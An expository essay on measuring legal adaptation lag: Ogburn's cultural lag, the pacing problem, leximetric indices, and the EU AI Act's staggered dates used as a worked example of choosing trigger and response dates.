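# Measuring how fast law adapts to new technology in different jurisdictions

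## The claim that law lags behind technology, and the idea of measuring law

People in legal and political debates often claim that law lags behind technology. In this view, people start to use an invention, problems follow, and a court or legislature settles the rules only years later. Writers have made this complaint about railways, computers, in vitro fertilisation (IVF, in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body) and the internet. Although the complaint is about a length of time, very few people have measured it.

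Leximetrics, the research field with the most relevant tools, codes legal rules as numbers so that researchers can compare them across countries and years. Its usual unit is the jurisdiction, which is a country, state or union with its own power to make law. The field developed mainly in the study of finance and labour markets, where researchers were asking questions other than how fast law changes.

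### Cultural lag

The sociologist William F. Ogburn introduced the phrase "cultural lag" in his book *Social Change* (1922). According to *Sociology and Scientism*, he had earned his doctorate in 1911 for a statistical study of child labour laws. He published it as *Progress and uniformity in child-labor legislation* (1912), which describes a third of a century of American legislation.

Ogburn separated material culture (factories, machines, raw materials) from what he called adaptive culture, the customs, policies and laws through which people adjust to material conditions. When material conditions change first, adaptive culture usually follows after a delay, which he called a period of "maladjustment". He thought a society that planned far enough ahead could in principle change its laws first, but that modern societies rarely did.

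His one worked case was workmen's compensation in the United States, under which an injured worker receives a set payment without having to prove in court that the employer was at fault. Under the older negligence law, the worker had to sue, and the employer could answer that the worker had accepted the risks of the job, had been careless, or had been hurt through a fellow employee's fault. Ogburn argued that this did little harm when most people worked on farms or with hand tools and accidents were few. Machine industry changed that, but he had no early accident statistics to show when. So he took a more recent rate of about one death a year per thousand men in industrial jobs, applied it to the 3.5 million men who held such jobs in 1870, and got 3,500 deaths. He concluded that the country had needed compensation laws from some point between 1850 and 1870. Nearly all the heavily industrial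 states had them by the end of 1915, a lag of about half a century.

Ogburn did measure the lag, and more carefully than most later writers have tried to, but his end date is more reliable than his start date. Anyone can check the end date in the statute books. The start date depends on his judgement that 3,500 deaths a year were enough to make the laws due. With a threshold of 10,000 deaths a year, his own figures would put the start in 1900, when 10 million men held industrial jobs, and the lag would shrink to fifteen years.

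Ogburn conceded that whether an old arrangement still fits is often a matter of opinion, and that once somebody thinks of a better law, the existing one will seem to lag even if nothing else has changed. According to *Theoretical inertia in American sociology*, critics attacked the concept of lag as subjective, but it stayed in use because it let social scientists take sides while looking impartial.

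### The pacing problem

Ogburn held that law lags behind technology. *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011) makes the stronger claim that the gap is widening, which it calls the pacing problem. In his chapter, Gary Marchant argues that computing power, biological knowledge and DNA sequencing are growing exponentially, while lawmakers write rules that assume a static world and the institutions that could revise those rules have slowed down.

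His example of the first problem is American air pollution law. In 1990 Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to the ozone limit then in force, even though the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to keep reviewing that limit. When the agency changed the limit in 1997, the duties no longer made sense. The writer Larry Downes had already put the general idea more memorably in 2009 as the "law of disruption", which The Bridge (2018) quotes: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally".

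In his introduction to the 2011 book, Andrew Askland argues that the gap between law and technology matters because technologies become "locked in". Once other economic and technical systems depend on a design, changing it is hard or impossible, even if a better alternative was available early on. Law that arrives late may therefore be unable to do what it could have done earlier.

Marchant and colleagues support the claim of a growing gap with growth curves for technology, but for law they offer only examples and statements by experts in several fields that the rules are falling behind. The experts may well be right, but their opinions cannot show that the delay is longer now than it was in 1950. Showing that would require delays for older and newer technologies, measured in the same way. Even then, a "growing gap" could mean either that legislators take more years to respond or that they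 take the same number of years while technology changes more in the meantime. Law would have become slower only in the first case.

Some scholars reject the claim that law lags behind technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the general tools of the common law, the body of rules that judges build up case by case, can already govern new technology, and that legislation passed in fear of an invention protects established firms and suppresses experiment. Lyria Bennett Moses, an Australian legal scholar, makes a more modest objection in *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*. She argues that people who complain that law cannot keep up seldom define keeping up, and that most new technology requires no change in the law. For example, existing murder law covers killing someone with a newly designed device.

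A jurisdiction that has passed no new statute on a technology may be late, or it may have had adequate law all along. To tell which, a researcher first has to establish coverage, meaning whether any law, old or new, applies to the technology.

### Four ways in which law can fail to fit

In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) sets aside the idea of a race between law and technology and divides the legal problems that technological change creates into four types.

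Sometimes a new technology has no rule to cover it. Nobody needed a law about vehicles on fixed track until engineers could build railways. The missing rule need not be a prohibition, since governments have subsidised railways and required health insurers to cover IVF.

Sometimes law exists but lawyers can't predict how courts will apply it. In *Davis v. Davis*, three Tennessee courts each found law to apply to a divorcing couple's dispute over their frozen embryos, but they reached different results. The trial judge treated the embryos as children and awarded them to the wife. The court of appeals gave the couple joint control. The state's supreme court held that embryos were neither persons nor property, and balanced the two parties' interests.

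In other cases the rule is clear but covers too little or too much for its purpose. American courts used to admit a business record as evidence without testimony from its author only if, among other conditions, it was the original entry or the first permanent copy. Computers overwrite their records constantly, so the rule excluded reliable accounts, and many courts altered it to admit them. A ban on vehicles in a park, meant to keep the park quiet, would cover too much because it would also exclude a silent and harmless car.

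The last problem is obsolescence, when the reason for a rule no longer holds. Under a provision California enacted in 1872, a married woman's child was conclusively presumed to be her husband's if the couple lived together and he was not impotent. This made sense when there was hardly any other way to establish paternity. Courts began to hear evidence from blood tests in the 1930s, but California did not change the rule to allow for them until 1980. That lag of over forty years is close to Ogburn's half-century, and it occurred in an area of family law that rarely comes up in debates about technology.

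Bennett Moses's list is useful for counting, though she did not write it for that purpose, because different problems tend to end in different legal acts. A missing rule usually requires a new statute. A court may resolve an uncertainty or extend a poorly targeted rule, and an obsolete rule may stay in the code unused, without any legal act ending it. A researcher who counts only new statutes will capture much of the first problem and little of the others.

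### Where a legal response can come from

Statutes, the laws that a legislature passes, are public and dated, and they make up most of legal databases. They change slowly because each change needs a place on the legislature's crowded agenda.

Regulations, in the ordinary sense, are detailed rules that a government agency writes under powers that a statute gives it. Bennett Moses expects an agency with technical experts to update its rules faster than a typical legislature could. Marchant and colleagues report that agencies have become slower. The two claims are compatible, because an agency can be slower than it used to be and still be quicker than a parliament. American agencies did lose one advantage in 2024, when the Supreme Court overruled the *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. (The European Union uses the word in another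 sense. An EU regulation is itself binding law in every member state, while an EU directive sets a result that each state must then write into its own law, a step known as transposition.)

Court decisions matter everywhere, but they matter more in common law countries, which took their legal tradition from England. There, judges' rulings on particular disputes shape the law for later cases. Civil law countries, whose tradition goes back to Roman law, rely mainly on statutes and comprehensive codes. A judge can extend an old rule to a new technology in a single ruling, without a parliamentary majority, but only after someone sues. Whether common law systems adapt faster is disputed.

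Agencies also issue guidance, such as manuals, policy statements and codes of practice, which explains how they read the law but does not bind the courts. Guidance can come early but prove unreliable. In 1995 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law against discrimination at work, stated in its compliance manual that the Americans with Disabilities Act protected people whose genes put them at risk of a disease they did not yet have. The Supreme Court later read the Act as covering only impairments that are present or that an employer wrongly believes to be present, which Bennett Moses takes as an implicit rejection of the Commission's view. Recording 1995 as the date on which American law dealt with genetic discrimination would therefore have counted a protection that workers could not rely on in court.

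### Turning law into numbers

Ogburn's early work on child labour statutes had no direct successors, and the best-known modern scores came from economists. In *Law and Finance* (1998), La Porta, Lopez-de-Silanes and colleagues examined whether laws protecting investors differ between countries, and whether the differences help explain who owns companies. They scored rules of company and bankruptcy law in 49 countries, such as whether voting rights are tied to dividend rights so that each share carries one vote. Common law countries scored highest for investor protection and countries in the French civil law tradition lowest. Where protection was weak, a few large shareholders tended to own the big companies. Later recoding of the shareholder scores overturned some of these results.

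Even if the scores are sound, the design could not have shown how fast law changes, because it compares countries at one point in time. It also depends on each country's legal family staying fixed. La Porta and colleagues treated that family as already settled by history, often through conquest or colonisation, and classified each country by the laws it first adopted, even where legislators had since revised them heavily.

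The word "leximetrics" appeared a few years later. In *Leximetrics*, Cooter and Ginsburg (2002) asked why the same laws are longer in some countries than in others. They counted the words in national laws that put EU directives into effect, as a rough measure of how specific each text is. The British law on European works councils (bodies that represent the employees of multinational firms) had 20,676 words and the Finnish one had 1,204, after an adjustment for language. Their explanation was that legislators spell out details when they expect judges or officials to depart from their wishes.

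One of their directives concerned electronic commerce, so it was a response to a new technology. Five of their fifteen countries have no figure for it, because not every government had yet reported its implementing law. Those gaps are a nuisance in a study of the length of laws, but in a study of speed they would have been among the most interesting entries, provided somebody checked whether the law was late or only the government's report of it.

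Researchers at Cambridge's Centre for Business Research have built the datasets that come closest to a record of legal change. They began in 2005, at first for a project on law, development and finance. The purpose of coding laws, according to *The CBR-LRI Dataset* (Adams, Bastani and colleagues), is to measure how the content of legal rules varies between countries and over time, so that statisticians can study its social and economic effects. *Leximetric Datasets* (Deakin, Armour and colleagues, 2025) covers labour laws in 117 countries from 1970 to 2022, and shareholder and creditor protection in 30 countries from 1990 to 2013. A newer dataset codes the regulation of platform work, which people get through an app, in 95 countries from 2016 to 2025.

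Because these series run over many years, they show roughly when a country's law changed, which the 1998 scores do not. The platform work data also concern a technology. But the Cambridge group set out to record what the rules are and how they develop, and none of these projects, including the investor scores, was built to measure how fast law responds to technology. Measuring a lag also requires a starting date, such as when platforms arrived in each country or first caused harm there, and scores for legal content do not provide one.

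They and similar sources can supply evidence of three quantities: the date of a response, its content, and its spread across jurisdictions. Ogburn's compensation laws illustrate all three. Even the date can be hard to settle. Maryland passed a limited compensation law in 1902 that did not survive constitutional challenge, and it is not obvious whether that counts. On content, Ogburn noted that many of the state laws were optional for employers and that in most states they probably reached no more than three-quarters of employees, so two states with the same date could differ a good deal in what they had done. On spread, five states had laws in force at the beginning of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 40 by 1920. In January 1922 six of the 48 still had none. The lag for those six could not yet be calculated, and an average over the other 42 would have made the country look quicker than it was.

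## What an adaptation lag is: when the clock starts and when it stops

Ogburn got his half-century for compensation laws by subtracting one date from another, and any measure of law's speed has the same form. An adaptation lag is the time between a stated trigger event, from which the count begins, and a stated legal response, which ends it. For jurisdiction *j* and technology *k*:

L(j, k) = R(j, k) − T(j, k)

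An adaptation lag is *R* − *T*, where *R* is the date of the response and *T* is the date of the trigger. Researchers can reasonably choose several different dates for each, so two of them can calculate lags of opposite sign for the same law.

### Starting the clock

Bennett Moses is interested in technologies that let people do something they could not do before. IVF, for instance, created a new thing, the embryo outside the body. On that view, the clock should start when the new conduct becomes possible in practice, which may be long after somebody has the idea. Many inventions, such as the electric can opener she mentions, never call for a legal response. She sets aside inventions that affect the law only through slow economic change, such as a marginally cheaper way of making widgets, for which no single starting date would make much sense.

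The first sale is easier to date, since companies and newspapers usually record it, but a product with a hundred buyers gives legislators little reason to act. Mass use is closer to the moment when rules start to matter. Dating it requires a threshold, though, and a technology can take decades to spread from a tenth of households to half.

Starting the clock at first sale rather than mass use can make law appear to have sped up. Margan's *The Pacing Problem Unplugged Part 1* points out that industrial technologies took years or decades to spread widely, while recent ones spread much faster. Suppose an old technology took twenty years to reach mass use and a new one took two, and legislators acted five years after mass use in both cases. Counted from mass use, the lag is five years both times. Counted from first sale, it falls from 25 years to seven, but only because the new technology spread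 faster.

Starting the clock at the first harm fits the usual complaint best, because people object to the damage done while they wait for a law. But somebody has to notice the harm and trace it to the technology, and later research can push the date back. Ogburn needed a threshold here too, and used 3,500 deaths a year. Public alarm leaves a clearer record, in newspaper coverage and questions in parliament. But alarm is often what moves legislators to act, so lags counted from it will tend to be short, and the clock never starts for a technology that harms people without causing alarm.

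Some of this matters less than it seems. If a researcher compares countries on one technology and uses a single worldwide trigger, the trigger drops out:

(R₁ − T) − (R₂ − T) = R₁ − R₂

If all countries share the same trigger, a country that legislated three years before its neighbour has a lag three years shorter, whichever trigger the researcher picked. The choice of trigger matters for comparisons between technologies. It also matters if each country gets its own trigger because the technology reached it at a different time, in which case the last country to legislate may have the shortest lag.

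### Stopping the clock

Legal responses come in a rough order. A court ruling may be the earliest, but it settles the law only within that court's territory, and a higher court can reverse it. A bill shows that legislators have noticed the technology, although many bills never become law. Enactment marks the political decision. The text becomes law when it enters into force, but it may not yet require anything of anyone, because legislators often set later dates for particular duties to apply. Detailed rules, such as agency regulations and technical standards, specify what firms have to do. First enforcement is when an authority first uses the law against somebody.

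Enactment and entry into force concern the text of the rules, or law on the books, while enforcement concerns how officials and courts apply them, or law in action. A researcher who wants to know when people had to change their behaviour will prefer the later dates, but a law that everybody obeys may never produce an enforcement case.

### The EU AI Act, counted several ways

The EU's AI Act shows how far apart these dates can be. It bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and imposes heavier duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that sorts job applications or AI in surgical robots. A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots.

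In this example, the trigger is OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, which brought such models to a mass public. The table gives the lag to each possible response, to the nearest month. Most of the dates come from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, which includes an amendment of July 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date of the first requests.

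| Legal response | Date | Months after ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Commission proposes the Act | April 2021 | −19 |
| EU publishes the final text | 12 July 2024 | 19 |
| Act enters into force | 1 August 2024 | 20 |
| First bans apply | 2 February 2025 | 26 |
| Duties on general-purpose models apply | 2 August 2025 | 32 |
| Commission may enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | 44 |
| Commission's AI Office sends its first formal requests for information | 24 August 2026 | 45 |
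| Ban on "nudification" apps applies | 2 December 2026 | 48 |
| High-risk duties apply to listed uses, such as hiring | 2 December 2027 (originally 2 August 2026) | 60 (originally 44) |
| High-risk duties apply to AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 (originally 2 August 2027) | 68 (originally 56) |

The lags range from minus 19 months to plus 68. The arithmetic in every row is right, but both extremes pair ChatGPT with rules that have little to do with it. The Commission proposed a law on AI 19 months before ChatGPT's release, but according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), the Council and the Parliament added the chapter on general-purpose models after that proposal. The duties due in August 2028 concern AI built into products such as medical devices. Legislators would have had reason to write them even without chatbots, and a sensible trigger for them would be the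 first use of AI in those products.

The range narrows if the trigger and the response must concern the same thing. The rules that bear most directly on ChatGPT are the chapter on general-purpose AI and the duty to mark AI-generated content, which systems already on the market had to meet by 2 December 2026. For these rules, the lag is 19 months to the published text, 32 to the first duties, 44 to the power to enforce those duties, and 48 to the marking duty. The range is still wide, but all four dates mark stages of the same response.

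Moving the trigger date shifts every row of the table by the same number of months. OpenAI opened an earlier language model, GPT-3, to outside developers in June 2020. If the clock starts then, the proposal came about ten months after the trigger instead of nineteen months before it, and entry into force came about fifty months after.

The table leaves out some possible stopping points, such as the first official technical standard. The Act presumes that a system built to an official standard complies with the corresponding duties. European Parliament Research reports that the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to write standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. They missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, appeared in October 2026, and the rest were still in preparation. The Commission had not yet asked for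 standards for general-purpose models and relies instead on a code of practice, which carries no such presumption. A researcher who stops the clock at the first official standard therefore cannot yet measure a lag for general-purpose models, four years after ChatGPT's release.

A single lag for the EU leaves out the work that the Act assigns to the 27 member states. They were due to name supervisory authorities and pass laws on penalties by 2 August 2025. In June 2026, ten months later, Cullen International (2026) found a national AI law in force in only four of the 21 states it surveyed: Denmark, Finland, Italy and Slovenia. Ten others had bills.

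First enforcement is no firmer an endpoint. The AI Office sent requests for information three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the general-purpose AI rules, which is fast, but such requests are mild enforcement. If only a formal investigation counts, the clock may still have been running on 6 December 2026, when *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission could open probes of the two companies that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

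### Cases that do not fit the subtraction

The lag is negative when the law comes before the technology. Several countries banned human cloning before anyone could do it, although Margan calls a rule for something nobody has yet invented "an oxymoron". A negative lag can reflect foresight, but it can also result from how the dates were chosen, as with the AI Act's minus 19 months, so somebody has to read the early text and check that it deals with the technology in question. Researchers should also keep negative lags out of simple averages, because a law ten years early and a law ten years late average to zero, which would look like perfect timing.

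In other cases old law already applies. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data. It relied on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which had applied since 2018 and which legislators had drafted without chatbots in mind. The order came sixteen months before the AI Act entered into force. People disagree about how much such old law counts for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page says existing legislation gives "some protection" but is insufficient for the particular problems of AI, though the Commission was defending a law it had proposed.

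When old law already covers a new technology, none of the ways to measure the lag is neutral. Scoring it as zero assumes that the old law was adequate. Counting the time until the first ruling or order that applies the old law measures how soon someone complained. Leaving out technologies that needed no new law is the most tempting choice and probably the worst, because the sample then contains only cases in which law had to change, which makes law as a whole look slower than it was. It seems better to record separately whether existing law covered the technology on the day it arrived, and to compute a lag only where it did not.

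A lag measured to a planned date of application changes if that date is postponed. The original AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the start of the duties for hiring software and other listed high-risk uses. The Commission proposed to delay them on 19 November 2025, in its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The Parliament approved the change on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) entered into force on 27 July, six days before the duties would have begun. A researcher who looked up the date on 26 July would have calculated a lag of 44 months, and one who looked a day later would have got 60. An earlier version of the European Commission's timeline still lists August 2027 as the date by which the Act takes full effect. A dataset that includes dates of application should therefore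 record when the coder looked up each date and keep future dates separate from past ones.

The same amendment also contains a fast response, a ban on AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent (known as "nudification" apps). Legislators justified the ban by developments since they had adopted the Act, particularly the spread of nudification apps. It applied from 2 December 2026, about four months after the amendment entered into force. Coders who give each statute one date would not record that the same regulation postponed some duties by a year or more and quickly added a new prohibition.

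The original Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force, while the amendment took eight. Changing dates in an existing law is a smaller job than writing one, so the difference doesn't show that the EU had become faster.

A dataset that holds only the date of first enactment will still list a jurisdiction as having responded long after it has repealed the law, or after a court has struck the law down, as happened to Maryland's compensation law of 1902. Recording each law's start date and, where there is one, its end date avoids this error.

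Finally, the response may never come. The lag is then longer than the time that has passed so far by an unknown amount, which statisticians call censoring. This applied to 17 of the 21 states in Cullen International's survey. A missing law can also mean that legislators considered one and decided against it. That is a kind of legal response, but it leaves no date in the statute book, so a researcher has to check the parliamentary record to distinguish it from neglect.

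### From a long lag to bad law

Even a well-measured lag is only a length of time. People who complain about lagging law usually mean something more, that the law has adapted badly. Their argument needs several steps:

1. Legislators or courts responded to a technology only some time after it arrived.
2. Until they responded, no adequate rule governed it.
3. They could have made an equally good rule sooner.
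4. The rule would have gone on working, so an earlier one would have meant more years of good law.
5. Therefore the law adapted badly.

The AI Act's dates show how much the opening claim depends on the choice of trigger and response. Even if everyone agrees on the dates and the lag is long, each of the other steps can still fail.

A new technology was already adequately governed if older rules were broad enough to cover it. Legislators sometimes aim for this breadth through technology-neutral drafting, which means writing rules about conduct or results rather than particular devices. New York requires drivers to keep at least one hand on the wheel, which makes little sense for a car that drives itself. A duty to keep the vehicle under control would probably stay suitable for longer, but it would give today's drivers less specific guidance.

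Bennett Moses doubts that drafting can do this alone. In her view, it can secure fair treatment for the technologies that exist when legislators write the statute, but agencies, courts and law reform bodies have to deal with later ones. The American wiretapping statutes are an example. They protected "electronic communications", which sounds general. But Congress had defined the phrase in terms of the "transfer" of messages, and so built in an assumption about how messages travel. In a case brought by the company Steve Jackson Games, the Secret Service had seized a computer that hosted a bulletin board and had read and deleted e-mails stored on it. The court held that this did not break the wiretapping laws, because the e-mails were in storage.

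The Collingridge dilemma, named after David Collingridge, is an argument against the claim that an equally good rule could have come sooner. Margan describes it as a problem of control. While a technology is young, governments can steer it easily but cannot foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, the technology has become part of the economy and society, and control is costly and difficult. Askland warns that technologies become locked in, but the dilemma adds a reason for patience. Waiting is worthwhile as long as the improvement to the rule from another year of evidence outweighs the harm and entrenchment that year would bring. On this reasoning, the best lag is often longer than zero, and Margan accordingly describes some delay as "planned and constructive". A regulator who acts at once may also waste the effort if the technology never catches on.

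Margan does not think this excuses waiting in every case. He argues that AI changes and spreads so quickly that rules can be out of date when they take effect, and that a planned delay could end very badly. Researchers also can't tell from a lag in months whether governments were learning anything. They would have to look at what governments did in the meantime, such as running trials or commissioning studies. The 2026 postponement is a useful test because the legislators gave their reasons. Standards and guidance were late, some national authorities did not yet exist, and keeping the old date would have raised the cost of compliance. These may be good reasons, but they concern unfinished preparations, and nobody claimed to need more time to find out what high-risk AI does. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act overregulates, argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes were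 mostly cosmetic and that Brussels had only gained time.

Legal obsolescence complicates the remaining claim, that an early rule would have gone on working. *A First Approach to Legal Obsolescence in an Age of Technological Change* (Salvador, 2026) reviews 62 works that call legal rules obsolete, the oldest from 1930 and fifty of them published since 2000. Older writers mostly worried about outdated statutes that legislatures had not repealed, while more recent ones mostly worry that new rules on technology will go out of date almost at once. Few define the term. Salvador defines a rule as obsolete when changed circumstances have undermined its assumptions and made it less likely to produce predominantly desirable social effects.

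He finds that this happens in four ways, which can overlap. People may stop obeying the rule, as when the internet made copyright infringement easy to commit and hard to prevent. People may obey it without achieving its aim, as with the wiretapping laws, which left stored e-mail unprotected. The aim may lapse, as with the Californian presumption about a husband's paternity. Or the rule may start to do harm. The old property doctrine that a landowner's rights reached up to the heavens did little damage until aeroplanes arrived, and American courts then dropped it.

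Salvador distinguishes lag, which is a process, from obsolescence, which is the condition of a particular rule. That makes the two easy to combine. Consider two countries over the twenty years after a technology arrives. The first legislates in year 2, its law is obsolete by year 6, and it passes a replacement in year 14. It has a lag of two years and ten years of working law. The second legislates in year 7 and its law lasts, so it has a lag of seven years and thirteen years of working law. Some early laws on digital signatures became obsolete, as the first country's original law did.

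Salvador's sample cannot show what share of fast laws fail early, because it consists of works whose authors already thought some rule was obsolete. The idea that technology makes rules obsolete faster than other social change does is mostly a shared impression in this literature. Salvador also acknowledges that he has no measurable indicators of obsolescence yet. Some would be fairly easy to build, such as infringement rates for rules that people have stopped obeying. Judging whether a rule's aim has lapsed or its effects have become harmful is harder, because people will disagree about what the law should achieve. Frequent amendment is an ambiguous indicator. EU legislators amended the AI Act less than two years after it entered into force, which could mean that it had become outdated quickly, that they were paying attention, or that the original timetable was unrealistic.

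The argument survives these objections fairly well for Ogburn's compensation laws. The employer's defences had made negligence law a poor substitute. Legislators can have learned little by waiting after 1884, when Germany introduced compulsory accident insurance that they could study. Compensation laws have also lasted, and American states still run such schemes. The lag itself is not evidence for any of these points. If negligence law had paid injured workers reliably, the same half-century lag would have been no ground for complaint.

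## How a leximetric index is built, and what its scores mean

Ogburn worked out one lag by reading one country's compensation laws. To compare many countries over several decades, a researcher needs a record of each country's law in each year, in a form that a computer can sort. A leximetric index is such a record. Its makers score how strict each legal rule is, usually from 0 to 1, and combine the scores into one figure for each country and year. The Cambridge labour index is among the largest, and its makers have explained their choices in unusual detail.

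### The seven steps

Adams and colleagues divide the work into seven steps. They draw on a 2008 handbook from the European Commission and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

1. Name the concept, the thing the researchers want to measure. For the Cambridge team this is labour regulation, meaning how far the law protects workers and binds employers.
2. Choose a construct, something observable that can stand in for the concept. The team chose the content of published legal rules.
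3. Pick indicators, the separate items that make up the construct. The labour index has 40, in five groups: forms of employment, working time, dismissal, employee representation and industrial action.
4. Write a coding algorithm for each indicator, a set of instructions for turning a legal text into a number.
5. Fix the measurement scale. Here it runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means more protection for workers.
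6. Assign weights, which determine how much each indicator counts.
7. Aggregate the indicators, by adding or averaging them, into a composite score.

The first two steps determine what a score means. The OECD says its employment index measures the strictness of the law, and the World Bank said its version measured rigidity. Adams and colleagues object that both words assume labour law does harm, when economists wanted the data to find out whether it does. But "strictness score" need not imply harm, since a demanding rule can be a good one.

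The Cambridge creditor index has a clearer example of a score that depends on a theory. When a company goes bankrupt, some countries require other claimants to be paid before secured lenders. Armour, Dimitrova and Mollica (2016), in *CBR Extended Creditor Protection Index 1990-2013*, give those countries lower scores because they assume that the practice harms creditors as a group more than it helps them. They add that the values should be reversed if this assumption is false. Reversing them would not change the year in which a country's score moved, but a reform that had raised the score would lower it.

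### From a legal text to a number

Binary coding records whether a rule exists. A country might score 1 if reinstatement is the normal remedy for unfair dismissal, and 0 if workers have no right to it. The Labour Rights Index, which WageIndicator publishes for 145 countries, records only whether legislation exists. Binary scores are easy to check, but a score of 1 stays the same if the legislature later strengthens the rule.

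Normalised coding rescales a number that is already in the law. The creditor index does this with the minimum capital a person needs to found a private company. A minimum of €25,000 scores 1, so a minimum of €10,000 would score 0.4. Coders sometimes still have to use judgement. Argentine law set no minimum for limited liability companies, and the country scores 0 until 2002. From 2003 the companies inspectorate refused to register firms with too little capital, and the coders raised the score to 0.1, although there was still no statutory amount to rescale.

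Graduated coding gives intermediate scores to rules of intermediate strength, and most of the Cambridge labour indicators use it. The first indicator concerns who decides whether a worker is an employee. A country scores 0 if the parties can simply declare the worker self-employed, 0.5 if the worker's status depends on their contract, and 1 if the law imposes employee status whenever certain facts are present, such as a particular form of payment.

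*The Impact of Labour Laws on the Labour Share of National Income* (Billa, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) gives the British scores for this indicator. The score is 0.5 from 1970 and falls to 0.33 in 2013, when employees became able to give up some rights in return for company shares. It returns to 0.5 in 2016, when the government withdrew the tax subsidies for such deals. In 2021 it rises to 0.75, after the Supreme Court's Uber ruling indicated that drivers could be workers with a right to the minimum wage. A different coder might have left the score at 0.33 in 2016, since the reform concerned tax. The algorithm also does not determine whether the Uber ruling justified a rise of 0.25 or 0.2.

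### Rules for awkward cases

A coder also has to decide which kinds of rule to count. Mandatory rules bind people whatever they agree, default rules apply unless people contract out of them, and optional rules allow people to adopt an arrangement if they wish. Spamann (2006), in *On the Insignificance and/or Endogeneity*, argues that any of these choices can be defensible, depending on the hypothesis, as long as the coder treats every country the same way for a given indicator. The Cambridge labour index includes mandatory and default rules. A default rule scores close to 1 if contracting out is difficult, and 0.5 or less if it is easy.

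In federal states, the team codes the law of the state or province where the most significant firms are based. If that isn't possible, it codes federal law or sometimes a mixture. This rule would give Ogburn's compensation laws a single date for the United States and hide their spread from five states to forty. Where the law treats groups of workers differently, the team codes the less protective standard. If a legislature protected office staff and extended the protection to factory workers ten years later, the data would therefore show it only from the later date.

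The team codes court rulings as well as statutes because a ruling can matter as much as a statutory provision. It does so even in civil law countries, where rulings are not formally a source of law. Agency regulations and collective agreements count only if they are imposed on employers from outside, as when legislation extends an agreement to a whole sector. Non-binding guidance, such as the 1995 American manual on genetic discrimination, would not count.

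The team codes a statute in the year it comes into force and a ruling in the year it is reported, and leaves out statutes that are not yet in force. Postponements like the AI Act's therefore don't affect the data, because they only move dates that are still in the future. But a year is a coarse unit for measuring speed. Laws that take effect on 31 December and the next day appear a year apart, while laws that take effect in January and December of the same year appear simultaneous. The rule is also hard to apply to a statute whose duties begin in stages, as the AI Act's do, because a coder would have to choose a year for each indicator separately.

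Rulings can be harder to date than statutes. German law had long let shareholders vote by proxy without specifying whether a company could collect the proxies itself, and most commentators thought it could not. Deutsche Telekom collected them itself in 1997. Courts upheld the practice in rulings that a law journal reported in 1998 and 1999, and in 2001 the legislature amended the statute on the assumption that the practice was lawful. Spamann dates the change to 1997, while the Cambridge rule would date it to 1998. He also concedes that the practice may have been legal all along, in which case the law did not change.

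### A worked example

Suppose that researchers want to index the rules on software with which employers monitor their staff, in two invented countries, A and B. They choose four indicators:

- Notice scores 1 if employers must tell staff about the monitoring, and 0 otherwise.
- Consultation scores 0.5 if employers must consult staff representatives, and 1 if they need their agreement.
- The fine is the maximum penalty, rescaled so that €100,000 or more scores 1.
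- The off-duty indicator scores 1 if the law bans monitoring outside working hours, and 0.5 if a contract can waive the ban.

At the start, A requires notice and has a maximum fine of €20,000, while B does not require notice and has a maximum fine of €40,000. In 2022, a law takes effect in A that requires consultation and bans off-duty monitoring unless the contract allows it. That same year, B's parliament passes a law that requires notice and raises the maximum fine to €100,000, but it doesn't take effect until January 2023.

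If *s* is the score on each indicator and *w* its weight, and the weights add up to 1, the index is

I = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄

With equal weights of 0.25, A's index for 2022 is (1 + 0.5 + 0.2 + 0.5) ÷ 4 = 0.55. In the last column of the table, the fine has a weight of 0.4 and the other three components have weights of 0.2 each.

| Country and year | Notice | Consultation | Fine | Off-duty | Index, equal weights | Yearly change | Index, fine counted double |
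|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 2021 | 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.30 | | 0.28 |
| A, 2022 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | +0.25 | 0.48 |
| A, 2023 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.48 |
| B, 2021 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | | 0.16 |
| B, 2022 | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.16 |
| B, 2023 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | +0.40 | 0.60 |

With equal weights, A scores 0.55 and B scores 0.50. If the fine counts double, B scores 0.60 and A scores 0.48. The legal texts don't show which weighting is right. The choice depends on whether the researcher thinks penalties matter more than the other rules.

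The index first moves in 2022 for A and 2023 for B, whichever weights the researcher uses. The date of a change is more robust than the level of a score, which helps anyone studying speed. The one-year gap between the countries comes from the dating rule, since both parliaments had acted by the end of 2022. The date is less reliable when some indicators rise while others fall in the same year, because the changes can cancel out. Billa and colleagues report that during the Covid-19 pandemic several countries tightened their controls on dismissal, in some cases while loosening the rules on overtime and fixed-term contracts. A composite score could show little movement in a year when legislators were unusually active, so it is safer to look for the first movement in any single indicator.

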